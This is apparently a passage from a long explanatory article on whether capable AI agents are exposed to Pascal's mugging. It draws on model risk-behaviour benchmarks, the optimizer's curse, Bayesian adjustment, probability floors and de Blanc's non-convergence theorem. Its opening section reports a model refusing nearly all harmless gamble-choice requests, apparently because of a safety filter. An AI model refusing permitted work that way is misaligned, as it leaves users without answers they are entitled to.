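Opus 5's answers also varied more than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, although the text of *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* describes Opus 5 as substantially more stable. In the paper's own figures, the spread of its certainty equivalent across repeated runs was 0.312 tokens, against at most 0.034 for the other three. Changing whether the sure amounts appeared together or separately moved Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 1.459 tokens and did not change the others.

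Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused every request to choose tokens for itself, even when the tokens had no further use, and 69% of requests to choose for a human. In the scenario about autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. This suggests that the refusals were not the more extreme risk aversion that Mikaelson and colleagues describe. They suspect that the wording triggered a safety filter. A refusal triggered that way would not show how the model weighs a gamble, and they left Opus 5.5 out of their main analysis.

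Even the models that were neutral about tokens became more cautious with large sums of money. In another experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million and stated the expected value in the prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral at $10, but at $10 million its certainty equivalent was about 8% below the expected value. The gap grew from about 5% to 15% for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. Two less capable models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of the expected value at all stakes. At high stakes, the less capable models therefore followed expected value more closely, contrary to the first premise.

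This caution would do little against a mugger if it stopped growing, because the mugger could offset a fixed 24% discount by raising the offer by about a third. To protect the model, the discount would have to keep growing with the stakes. The stakes tested went no higher than $10 million, so the results cannot show whether it does.

The researchers do not know why the frontier models behave this way, but they suggest that the models may have picked up human patterns from the training data or learned caution in later training. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that models can be made risk-averse deliberately, by training them towards a described character, and that the effect extended to settings outside the training. The models had between 9 billion and 31 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the result may not hold for larger models.

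Such guidance might even work better on more capable models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities that models state with the actions they take when a prompt gives them a decision rule. More capable models acted more consistently with the rule and their stated probabilities. Of the three models shown in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra was the most consistent, ahead of Qwen3 32B and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. Following the rule more strictly could increase exposure to Pascal's mugging if the rule were to maximize expected value, but would reduce it if the rule were to disregard very remote possibilities.

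### Caution in the St. Petersburg game

The St. Petersburg game tests whether a model will pay without limit for small chances of large prizes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, described the game to 28 models and asked each for the most it would pay to play. They used two settings of temperature, which controls how random the answers are. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 models named a finite sum and the median bid was $10. At zero, 25 did and the median was $20.

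The caution in these bids, which looks like ordinary human caution, mostly disappeared when the researchers ended the game after 20 tosses. Each of the 20 possible winning tosses adds $1 to the expected value. A run of 20 tails, which has a probability of 2^−20 and pays $2^20, adds another $1, for a total of $21. Huang and colleagues classified 26 of the 28 models, run at a temperature of 0.7, as "computationally rational". Most of these models bid exactly $21, although the category also includes infinite and impossible bids.

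The shortened game never pays more than the original and sometimes pays less. The median bid for the original was only $10, so many models must have offered more for the worse game. A player who pays $21 gets the money back only one time in 16, so a general reluctance to pay for unlikely prizes does not explain the low bids in the original game.

One plausible explanation is that the models recognized a famous puzzle. Many textbooks say that sensible people would pay only a few dollars to play the St. Petersburg game, and a model could repeat that answer without applying the principle behind it. The shortened version has no famous answer, so the model would have to calculate one. Huang and colleagues consider learned conventions a possible cause but do not claim to have identified the cause. The prompt may also have contributed. It required a specific number of dollars, which discourages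 an infinite bid, and gave 10, 20 and 100 as examples, the first two of which match the two median bids.

When Huang and colleagues asked models to calculate the game's expected value before bidding, 23 models still bid a finite sum and five bid an infinite one. A model can evidently report that a game has infinite expected value without offering to pay an infinite amount to play it.

The models came closest to being successfully mugged when the researchers told them they had either $100 or $10,000 and offered the original game again. In this test, 13 of the 28 models were classed as bidding all or nearly all of the money, or an infinite amount. When the models had to state the expected value first, the number rose to 18 at a temperature of zero and 19 at 0.7. Someone who pays $10,000 to play has a 1 in 8,192 chance of winning it back. Naming a budget seems to have given these models a limit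 to calculate towards, as the 20-toss rule did.

The study does not show that more capable models do this more often. It excluded models that could not calculate the game's expected value and ran most of the others with their thinking mode off. It does suggest that little can be inferred when a model turns down Pascal's mugging. The model may have read that one should refuse, and may still accept a wager with the same structure when it is presented as an investment or a research proposal.

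### Tiny probabilities and enormous payoffs

Most of the evidence for the first premise comes from gambles with moderate odds. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* uses only gambles with even odds, and it calls for further tests that pair a very low probability with an extreme payoff. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that asks models to choose between a sure good and, say, a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of something vastly better.

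Results at moderate odds are a poor guide to how a model would choose in a Pascal's mugging, because a distortion of probability that is small at moderate odds can be large at tiny ones. An agent that treated a probability p as p^0.8 would count an even chance as 57%, and one that used p^1.2 would count it as 44%. At 10^−15, the first would overstate the chance by a factor of 1,000 and the second would understate it by the same factor.

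Studies disagree on whether models give small probabilities too much or too little weight. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that models in a betting task acted as if unlikely events were even less likely than they were, and did so more than people. Ge and colleagues found that leading reasoning models gave slightly too much weight to small probabilities when the prompt stated them, and almost exactly the right weight when they saw a record of past results instead. Tak and colleagues found almost no distortion in Qwen3-4B.

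A mugger also does not state the true odds. Tak and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a choice between a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and a bet with an unknown chance, and it strongly preferred the known one. A model like this might follow expected value closely when the prompt supplies every number, but still turn down a stranger's offer because the odds are unclear. However, this caution might depend on the emotional tone of the prompt. The model gambled more often when told to act angry, even when the gamble's expected value was below the sure amount, and stopped gambling entirely when told to feel even mild fear.

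An experiment to fill the gap could ask a model to choose between saving 10 lives for certain and saving 100/p lives with probability p. The gamble is always worth 100 expected lives, so an agent that maximized expected lives would take it at every p. Researchers would start with p at one half, lower it to one in a million, then to 10^−15 and beyond, and record the p at which the model stopped taking the gamble.

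A second series with every number of lives multiplied by 100 would help explain why the model stopped. If the model ignored probabilities below some threshold, it would stop at the same probability in both series. If its utility rose with each life saved up to a fixed limit, it would stop at the same payoff, which would come at a probability 100 times higher in the second series. Repeating both series with thinking on and off, and across several generations of models, would show whether capability affected the stopping point.

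Some of the wagers should look like Pascal's mugging, and others should have the same structure in an unfamiliar setting, to help show whether the model is applying a principle or repeating a remembered answer. Researchers could also leave the probability out of the prompt and ask the model to estimate it as the promised payoff grew. This would also test the third premise by showing whether the estimate fell as fast as the payoff rose.

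A list of ready-made gambles cannot measure how a model treats wagers it comes up with on its own. To test that, researchers could give a model a research budget and realistic tools without mentioning long shots, then record how much of the budget it spends on any long shots it thinks of.

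## Errors in estimates and the effect of wider search

The argument that capability increases exposure assumes that an agent's expected values are correct. In practice an agent has to estimate them, and some of its estimates will be wrong. The more options it examines, the more likely it is to find one whose value it greatly overestimates. A wider search could therefore lead an agent to accept more bad wagers, while more accurate estimates would reduce that number.

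### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who always choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than that estimate. This holds even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. People are more likely to choose an option if they overestimate its value, so the errors for the chosen options do not average out.

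Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that works for any shape of error distribution. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning the estimate minus the true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. Since the best option's error averages zero, the chosen option's error averages zero or more.

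The effect is largest when all the options are equally good. Suppose each has a true value of zero, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them lie between −1 and 1. The highest of 10 estimates is then 1.54 on average, even though that option is no better than the rest. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives an average of 3.24 for 1,000 options and 4.87 for a million. The average grows slowly, reaching 6.45 for ten billion options according to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, and for n options it can never exceed √(2 ln n).

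Real differences between the options reduce the curse. With three equally good options, the average overestimate is 0.85. If their true values are −1, 0 and 1, it falls to 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a mistake in a simulation. Errors that all the options share do not matter, since they do not affect which one looks best. Smith and Winkler give the example of rival plans for an oil field that all rely on the same estimate of how much oil is there.

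Estimates of long shots are likely to be wrong by large factors, which makes the curse much worse. Suppose the errors in an agent's estimates have a standard deviation of three powers of ten, so that an estimate is often a thousand times too high or too low. Among ten equally good options, the estimate for the best-looking one will typically be about 40,000 times too high. Among a million, it will be about 400 trillion times too high.

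### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior for how good such options usually are. If the prior and the errors are both normal, the adjusted value is

prior mean + (estimate − prior mean) × prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

where variance is the square of the standard deviation. An accurate estimate hardly changes, while a very rough one moves almost all the way back to the prior mean. If the prior and the errors are right, an agent that chooses by adjusted values has no reason to expect disappointment on average.

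Suppose that the true values of the options have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and that the errors are equally spread out. The formula then halves every estimate:

| Options examined | Average estimate for the best-looking option | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The wider search increases the overestimate, but it also finds better options. Halving every estimate does not change how the options rank, so the agent chooses the same option but expects less from it. The lower estimate matters if the agent has to decide whether to give up something of known value for it.

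The correction does change the ranking of options when some estimates are much rougher than others. Suppose an agent compares 100 familiar options, whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 100 speculative ones, whose errors have a standard deviation of 10, with true values spread as before. The highest estimate averages about 25 among the speculative options and 2.8 among the familiar ones. The correction reduces these to about 0.25 and 2.2. An agent that used the uncorrected estimates would nearly always choose a speculative option, and would do much worse than if it had considered only the familiar ones.

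Ben-Haim objects that an agent may not know where to get the prior and the error distribution. If all the options were equally good, an agent that halved its estimates would still overvalue its choice by about 0.8 with ten options and 2.4 with a million. A correction that is too weak therefore slows the growth of the optimizer's curse as options are added, but does not stop it.

An agent can also correct too much. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to an influential use of this method, warns that whoever made an estimate may already have allowed for how rare good options are, in which case adjusting it again would count the same prior twice. An ideal reasoner that had weighed all its evidence against its prior would need no further correction.

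### Karnofsky's argument against literal estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied the correction to Pascal's mugging in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). The blog Coverage Critic (2019) points out that he did not mention the optimizer's curse directly. He objected to multiplying several rough guesses together and treating the result as an option's expected value, not to maximizing expected value itself.

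He compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second average more. To deal with this problem, BeerAdvocate, a beer-ranking website, in effect adds ten average reviews to each beer's own. With the site's average of 3.66, the same formula would give the restaurants scores of about 3.97 and 4.70.

For the mugging, Karnofsky supposes that experience gives an agent a normal prior for the value of its actions, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates that paying the mugger is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. The adjusted value is

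X × 1 / (1 + X²) = X / (X² + 1)

The adjusted value is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10 and about 0.001 when X is 1,000. Once X exceeds 1, a larger promise makes the offer less attractive. Karnofsky contrasts this with an agent that tries to be cautious by giving the estimate a 99.99% chance of being worthless. That agent values the offer at 0.0001X. When X is a million, this comes to 100, whereas the adjusted value is about one millionth.

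The result depends on two assumptions, one of which is that the error grows with the estimate. If the error's standard deviation stayed at 1, the adjusted value would be X/2, so a large enough promise would still have a higher adjusted value than the alternatives. The assumption is reasonable for a stranger's unsupported claim, which is hardly better evidence for a huge payoff than for none.

The other assumption is that the prior has thin tails, meaning it gives almost no probability to extreme values. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* calculates that Karnofsky's prior makes a value of 10 about 10^22 times less likely than a value of zero. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, the philosopher Toby Ord accepted the need to adjust estimates but denied that a normal or log-normal prior was right for the mugger. (Under a log-normal prior, the logarithm of the value follows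 a bell curve.) Karnofsky replied that such priors were more reasonable here than Ord thought, and that most of his own arguments did not depend on them.

An example from the same critique of Karnofsky shows why the tails matter. A donor thinks a research project has a 49.99% chance of being worth nothing, a 50% chance of being worth 1 and a 0.01% chance of being worth 100. An analysis then puts the value at 100. Such analyses are right half the time and otherwise give one of the three values at random. The result raises the chance that the project is worth 100 from 0.01% to only about 0.04%. The project's expected value rises from 0.51 to about 0.54, so the donor is right not to take the analysis literally.

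But if the top value were a million instead of 100, with the same probabilities, the expected value after the analysis would be about 400. The donor would have made the Bayesian adjustment correctly and still be acting on a 0.04% chance. Adjustment therefore protects an agent from the mugger only if the agent's prior makes enormous payoffs improbable enough. A prior based on complexity does not, because a short description can specify an enormous payoff.

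### The floor under tiny probabilities

An agent might try to escape the mugging by calculating that the mugger's claim has an extremely low probability. But the calculation could be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss this problem for scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. The calculation gives only the probability of X if A is true, written P(X | A). The overall probability is

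P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a calculation gives X a probability of 10^−30, but has a 10^−4 chance of being wrong, in which case X has a probability of 10^−3. The chance that the calculation is wrong and X happens is then 10^−7, so P(X) is at least that high. A calculated figure of 10^−40 or even zero would give almost the same result. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a real example of such small figures, reporting that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 at a conference on global catastrophic risks.

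Ord and colleagues cite evidence that mistakes are far more common than this. One analysis estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Another study found errors in about 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*.

Physicists had estimated the chance that a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory would produce a dangerous form of matter at less than 2 × 10^−9 per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so a 10^−4 chance of error in each would give it a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake. The argument did contain a mistake, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although people could not have observed the Earth's destruction and survived. The accelerator had run for five years before anyone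 noticed. A corrected analysis put the risk lower, below 10^−12 per year.

Errors can occur in either direction, but when the calculated probability is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. This can undo the agent's defence against a mugging. If a stranger claims control over 10^20 lives and the agent gives the claim a probability of 10^−30, the expected number of lives at stake is one ten-billionth. If the probability has a floor of 10^−7, the expected number is at least ten trillion.

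The size of the floor depends on P(X | not A), which need not be near 10^−3. Any particular sequence of 100 coin tosses has a probability of about 8 × 10^−31. Even if the coin is biased, most sequences remain almost as improbable, because there are so many. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that running a lottery requires reliable probabilities below one in a million. A stranger could also invent a great many stories, so the mugger's might be extremely improbable even if the agent's argument against it failed. But this would protect the agent at any stakes only if P(X | not A) fell as fast as the stakes rose, which would contradict the third premise.

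Several independent arguments can support a lower probability estimate than one argument can. If two arguments each have a 10^−4 chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 10^−8. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for combining arguments this way. Its arguments were that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would be unlikely to lose their electric charge in the way a dangerous scenario required, and that the survival of dense stars ruled out rapid destruction of the Earth even if both earlier arguments failed.

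Another worry is that the floor would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that keeping hold of the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world. Their answer relies on the same symmetry as the claim that a mugger's threat cancels out, and has the same weakness.

Karnofsky objected to this way of allowing for error because it resembles giving the mugger's estimate a 0.01% chance of being right. However, his thin-tailed prior also rests on an argument that could be mistaken. Under that prior, the chance that an action is worth more than 1,000 is below 10^−217,000. Suppose the agent allows a 1 in 10,000 chance that the right prior has a thick tail, where the probability of a value above v is 1/v². Even this small doubt raises the chance of a value above 1,000 to at least 10^−10.

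### When accuracy outweighs wider search

If errors follow a bell curve and stay constant in size, modest gains in accuracy can offset a much wider search. An agent that goes from examining 1,000 equally good options to a million can keep the overestimate the same by reducing its errors by a third. If it went from ten options to ten billion, it would have to cut its errors to about a quarter of their original size.

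A wider search does more harm when it brings in options that the agent understands poorly and the agent fails to allow for this. In the example with 100 speculative options, adding them lowered the average value of the agent's choice from 2.2 to about 0.25. If the agent had the right prior and an accurate idea of its own errors, extra options could on average only help it, apart from the effort of examining them, because it could ignore those that were not worth choosing.

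The possibility of error limits how low a probability an agent can justifiably assign to a mugger's claim, and the stakes can grow much faster than the agent's reliability. Suppose an agent has several independent arguments against the claim, each with a 10^−4 chance of failing, and the claim has a 10^−3 chance of being true if they all fail. The agent would need 25 such arguments to bring the expected number of lives below one for a claim about a googol lives. If the mugger simply changed "googol" to "googolplex", the agent would need about 2.5 × 10^99. Even finding 25 arguments that do not share a theory, a method or a blind spot would be very difficult.

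Greater accuracy can protect an agent against moderately large claims, but not against the largest ones unless the agent also assigns lower probabilities as the stakes rise. It also gives the agent no reason to refuse a long shot that it has valued correctly, even though the agent will almost certainly get nothing.

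## Why expected utility can fail to converge

Better estimates help an agent only if there is a correct expected value to estimate. If an agent considers every hypothesis a computer could run and its utility is unbounded, then under fairly weak assumptions its expected utilities have no finite value.

### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction uses the complexity penalty to predict the next item in a series of observations. It has four steps:

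1. List every program that a general-purpose computer can run, and treat each as a hypothesis about what the agent will observe.
2. Give a program that is k bits long a weight of 2^−k.
3. Discard every program whose output conflicts with the observations so far.
4. To find the probability of a particular next observation, add up the weights of the remaining programs that predict it, then divide by the total weight of all the remaining programs.

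Suppose only three programs remain, with lengths of 3, 5 and 6 bits. Their weights are 8/64, 2/64 and 1/64. If the shortest predicts a 1 and the others predict a 0, the probability of a 1 is 8/11, or about 73%.

The list of programs is infinite, but the predictions still converge. As long as no program is the opening part of another, the weights add up to at most one, so the programs beyond some length have very little total weight. Each program gives an observation a probability between 0 and 1, so these long programs can change the prediction only slightly.

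Expected utility lacks this safeguard because, as *Pascal's Muggle* points out, the agent multiplies each program's weight by a utility, which can be far larger than 1. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* gives a simple example in which, for each whole number m, a program reproduces everything the agent has observed and also runs a universe with utility m. These programs differ only in the part that specifies m, which takes about log₂ m bits, so each program's weight is roughly proportional to 1/m. Multiplying by m gives every universe the same contribution, as with the prizes in the St. Petersburg game.

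Each program must also mark where its number ends. Even if this doubled the number's length, the contributions would be proportional to 1/m, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … still grows without limit.

Sharply diminishing returns would make this sum converge, as Cramer's square-root utility function did for the St. Petersburg game. But they do not solve the general problem, because a short program can specify a number like 3^^^^3 without writing it out.

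### De Blanc's theorem

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, considers an agent that acts in cycles. In each cycle the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns a perception that depends on all the agent's actions so far. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened. Together, a policy and an environment determine an infinite sequence of perceptions. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it judges a policy by the average utility of these sequences, weighting each by the probability of its environment given the agent's experience.

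The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The agent gives a probability above zero to every computable environment, meaning every environment that a program could simulate.
- From an environment's program alone, a computer can calculate a positive number that the environment's probability is sure not to fall below. A complexity penalty meets this condition, because the computer only has to count the bits.
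- Utility depends only on the agent's perceptions.
- Utility is unbounded in a way that a computer can verify. However large a number one names, there is some finite run of perceptions after which a program can confirm that utility will be at least that large, whatever the agent perceives later.

De Blanc considers the assumption about perceptions not so plausible. He compares it to supposing that people care about their perceptions of family and friends but not about the family and friends themselves.

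If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or +∞. If it has no lower limit either, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. The earlier *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves a similar result for an agent that feeds a number into an unknown function and values the output. In that setting, the expected utilities of a computable utility function converge if and only if the function is bounded.

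The proof compares how fast utility can grow to how fast probability can shrink. It uses a relative of the Busy Beaver function, which measures how large an output short programs can produce. If all the programs that might output a whole number are put in a numbered list, B(n) is the largest output from the first n programs, ignoring any that never finish.

B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Suppose that some computable function f were always at least as large as B. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can refer to its own position in the list, so some program finds its position, m, and outputs f(m) + 1. This program is one of the first m, so B(m) must be at least f(m) + 1, which is a contradiction. If f were smaller than B only finitely many times, adding a large enough constant to f would make it always at least as large as B, and the same contradiction would follow.

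De Blanc next turns each program that finishes into an environment. If the program outputs N, its environment repeats everything the agent has perceived so far, searches for a continuation worth at least N, and shows it to the agent whatever the agent does. A computer can construct these environments and, by the assumption about probabilities, calculate a nondecreasing function q(n) such that each environment built from the first n programs has a probability of at least 1/q(n). The agent's evidence cannot reduce these probabilities, because the environments fit all of its experience.

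B(n) exceeds q(n) for infinitely many n. For each such n, the program with the largest output gives an environment with a utility of at least B(n) and a probability of at least 1/q(n), which adds at least 1 to the expected utility. A sum with infinitely many terms of at least 1 cannot converge. If utility is also unbounded below, the same construction produces infinitely many terms of −1 or less.

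The proof works even if utility rises extremely slowly, for example as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of lives saved, because the environments search for perceptions worth N units of utility, however many lives that takes.

### An agent with no ranking of its options

*Pascal's Muggle* describes this problem as worse than paying a mugger. An agent that pays the mugger at least ranks paying above refusing. If every policy has an expected utility of +∞, then paying, refusing and drinking poison are all tied. If every expected utility is undefined, the agent cannot compare the policies. In both cases, the ideal agent has no ranking of its options for a mugger to exploit.

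A possible way to still rank two policies is to take the difference between their utilities in each environment and add up those differences. The environments in de Blanc's proof would then add zero to the sum, because they show the agent the same perceptions whatever it does.

However, a small change to the proof brings the problem back. In some environments, the agent will receive the valuable perceptions only if it pays the mugger, and in others only if it refuses. The first group adds infinitely many terms above 1 to the difference, and the second adds infinitely many terms below −1. These terms might cancel if the agent added them in matched pairs, but the prior doesn't require that order, and the result would change if the agent used a different one.

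### A gamble better than all its prizes

The agent might try to rank gambles without calculating expected utilities. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) shows how hard this is using Lin, who values every dollar equally and owns a ticket for the St. Petersburg game. If the game paid nothing after n tosses without heads, it would be worth n dollars to her. The full game is better than any of these shortened versions, so she prefers it to any finite sum. But every possible payout is finite, so she prefers the game to each of its own possible outcomes.

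This preference can cost Lin money. Someone offers her $100 and a ticket for a separate St. Petersburg game in exchange for her own ticket, and she pays $50 for a car ride to make the trade. When she arrives, she learns that the other ticket has won $16. She does not yet know the result of her own ticket, so she values it at more than $116. She keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket had won.

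Lin violates an infinite version of the sure-thing principle, on which an agent should prefer A to B before learning the answer to some question if she would prefer A to B whatever the answer turned out to be. Whatever Lin learned her own ticket had won, she would prefer the other ticket, and whatever she learned the other had won, she would prefer her own. The principle therefore requires her to prefer each ticket to the other, which is impossible.

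The standard principle applies only to questions with finitely many possible answers. Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting it also support a version for infinitely many answers. An agent that violates either version can end up with a plan that is sure to be worse than another available plan, and may pay to avoid learning something relevant to its choice. People who reject those reasons in finite cases can also reject them in infinite cases.

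In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, Christiano (2022) derives a contradiction without assuming that the agent has a utility function, or even that its preferences are complete or transitive. The argument requires an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. It also requires a dominance principle: replacing every prize in a lottery with a better one improves the lottery, even if there are infinitely many prizes.

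Take a lottery with these prizes:

| Prize | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | … |

We can replace each prize with a coin toss between 0 and the next prize up. Every replacement is an improvement. For instance, a half chance of 3 is better than a sure 1. But the new lottery gives 0 half the time, 1 a quarter of the time, 3 an eighth of the time and so on, exactly like the original, so the lottery would have to be better than itself.

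Christiano's weaker principle leads to a contradiction if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. It holds that a mixture of lotteries that are all worse than some outcome is itself worse than that outcome, and likewise for better. Suppose a lottery has prizes of +1, −3, +9, −27 and so on, with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The prizes contribute 0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.6875 and so on to the expected utility. Pairing these terms from the start makes every sum negative, while leaving the 0.5 alone and pairing the rest makes every sum positive. By the principle, the lottery must then be both worse and better than nothing.

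These arguments depend on lotteries with infinitely many possible prizes. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker, 1993) extends expected utility theory to unbounded utility for distributions with a finite average, such as the normal distribution. Commenters on Christiano's post suggest that unbounded utility is acceptable if extreme outcomes are improbable enough, which a prior with both a complexity penalty and a leverage penalty might ensure. Christiano objects that a realistic agent that accepts unbounded utility should give some probability to encountering a St. Petersburg game. Even a tiny probability would make the expected utility of every action it could take infinite.

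Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to give up unbounded utility. Anyone who cannot do so may have to stop using probability distributions to represent uncertainty, at least when making decisions. That is a lot to give up, although the contradictions alone do not show which assumption is false.

### Ways to restore convergence

De Blanc's theorem does not apply to agents that violate one of its assumptions, such as agents that value the world itself rather than their perceptions of it. That description is more plausible for people, but expected utility can still fail to converge, because the example of universes worth m does not depend on perceptions.

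Expected utility can also converge when no computer can calculate the utility function. De Blanc gives the example of an agent that values complexity, measured by the length of the shortest program that generates its perceptions. This utility is unbounded, but its expected value is finite because only a long program can generate very complex perceptions, though few people have values like these.

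An agent could instead give less weight to programs that take a long time to run. Suppose it multiplies a program's weight by (1 − 1/R) for every step, where R is a large number. A program that runs for R steps keeps about 37% of its weight, while one that runs for 100R steps keeps about 4 × 10^−44. If simulating N people takes at least N steps, then beyond R people the weight falls faster than the number of people rises, so the expected number of people is finite. De Blanc's proof no longer works, because no computer can determine in general, from the program alone, how long a program will run.

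In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky called this kind of penalty a hack that solves the problem, but he doubted that explanations are less likely to be true because they take more computation. A crude simulation of one person's mind takes much less computation than real quantum physics, and tiny lights on a painted backdrop take less than galaxies, so a strong penalty on running time could lead an agent to believe that the galaxies are fake.

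A weak penalty avoids this and still makes the sum converge, but it leaves the agent exposed to the mugger. Suppose that R is 10^120, that the mugger's story has a weight of 10^−100 before the penalty, and that simulating a person takes only one step. A threat to 10^120 people would still put about 3.7 × 10^19 lives at stake in expectation, so the agent would give in.

The penalty also works only if large utilities take a long time to compute. If the agent valued a message announcing how many lives it had saved, a program could produce a huge utility almost at once by displaying "3^^^^3".

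Designers can also confine rewards to a fixed range. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and counts for 1% less than the one before, the total can never exceed 100. Programs that together have a one-in-a-million chance of being right can then change the expected utility by at most 0.0001. If the agent can collect rewards forever without discounting them, the total can still grow without limit, so it needs a limit too. This makes the approach a form of bounded utility, in which the agent gives very little weight to further gains once it is near the limit.

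The trouble might also lie in treating every infinite value as the same +∞. *Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio, 2020) instead uses John Conway's surreal numbers, which include infinite numbers such as ω that obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic. A coin toss for ω is worth 0.5ω, which is less than ω, and adding a prize of 10,000 for losing the toss raises its value to 0.5ω + 5,000. This answers the coin-toss objection to Pascal's wager, but the theory is limited to finitely many possible states of the world, so it doesn't cover Solomonoff induction, which has infinitely many.

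*Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) assigns values to infinite sums using the hyperreal numbers. In this system, 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω. Ord argues that, with such tools available, it is premature to adopt bounded utility merely to avoid infinite sums.

However, the results depend on the order of addition. Adding the St. Petersburg game toss by toss gives ω. Summing over the whole-number payoffs in order, as Ord does, gives about log₂ ω, which is infinitely smaller. For 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, the answer is about ω/2 or about −ω/2, depending on an arbitrary choice in constructing the hyperreals. An agent with utility unbounded in both directions could face sums like this and still not know whether an action was good or bad.

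Russell and Isaacs have a more general objection, which applies to any kind of number. Any sure outcome of finite value is worse than the St. Petersburg game, and any sure outcome of infinite value is better than anything the game can pay, so no sure outcome could be exactly as good as the game.

One outcome can be infinitely better than another without causing these problems, as long as there is no endless series of outcomes in which each is at least twice as good as the last. Bounded utility is therefore enough to avoid the problems, but not strictly necessary. *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (Russell 2020) represents the wider class of preferences with sequences of bounded numbers. The agent compares these sequences the way a dictionary orders words, looking at later entries only to break ties.

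### What this means for real agents

No real agent can carry out Solomonoff induction, because it would have to check infinitely many programs, and no general method can tell whether a program that has produced no output so far will ever produce any. A real agent considers finitely many hypotheses, so its expected utilities are finite and it can always rank its options. De Blanc's theorem does not imply that such an agent will be unable to choose or will pay a mugger.

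If the full sum does not converge, however, the agent's choice can depend on where it stops. Suppose that an agent is deciding whether to act, and that successive hypotheses contribute 0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.6875 and so on to the expected utility of acting, as in Christiano's lottery:

| Hypotheses considered | Expected utility of acting | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Act |
| 2 | −0.25 | Do nothing |
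| 3 | 0.875 | Act |
| 4 | −0.8125 | Do nothing |
| 20 | about −665 | Do nothing |
| 21 | about 998 | Act |

As the agent considers more hypotheses, its choice keeps reversing without getting closer to a correct answer, and the amount it would give up for its preferred option keeps growing. In this sense, considering more hypotheses increases the agent's exposure but does not determine whether it will favour the mugger. Two equally capable agents with the same prior and utility function could disagree because one searched short programs first and the other searched fast ones first.

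Some divergent sums are more stable than this. Ord points out that expected values can be infinite even without exotic hypotheses. If humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction, its expected future in years is one divided by that risk. If the risk is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 1%, the average over all the possible risks is infinite. Yet an agent that ignored the possibility of a risk below one in a million would expect about 920 years, and one that ignored only the possibility of a risk below one in a trillion would expect about 2,300. Making the cutoff a million times smaller multiplies the estimate by only 2.5. In de Blanc's construction, by contrast, considering one more program can make the contribution of all the earlier ones negligible.

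## Priors that fall as the claimed stakes rise

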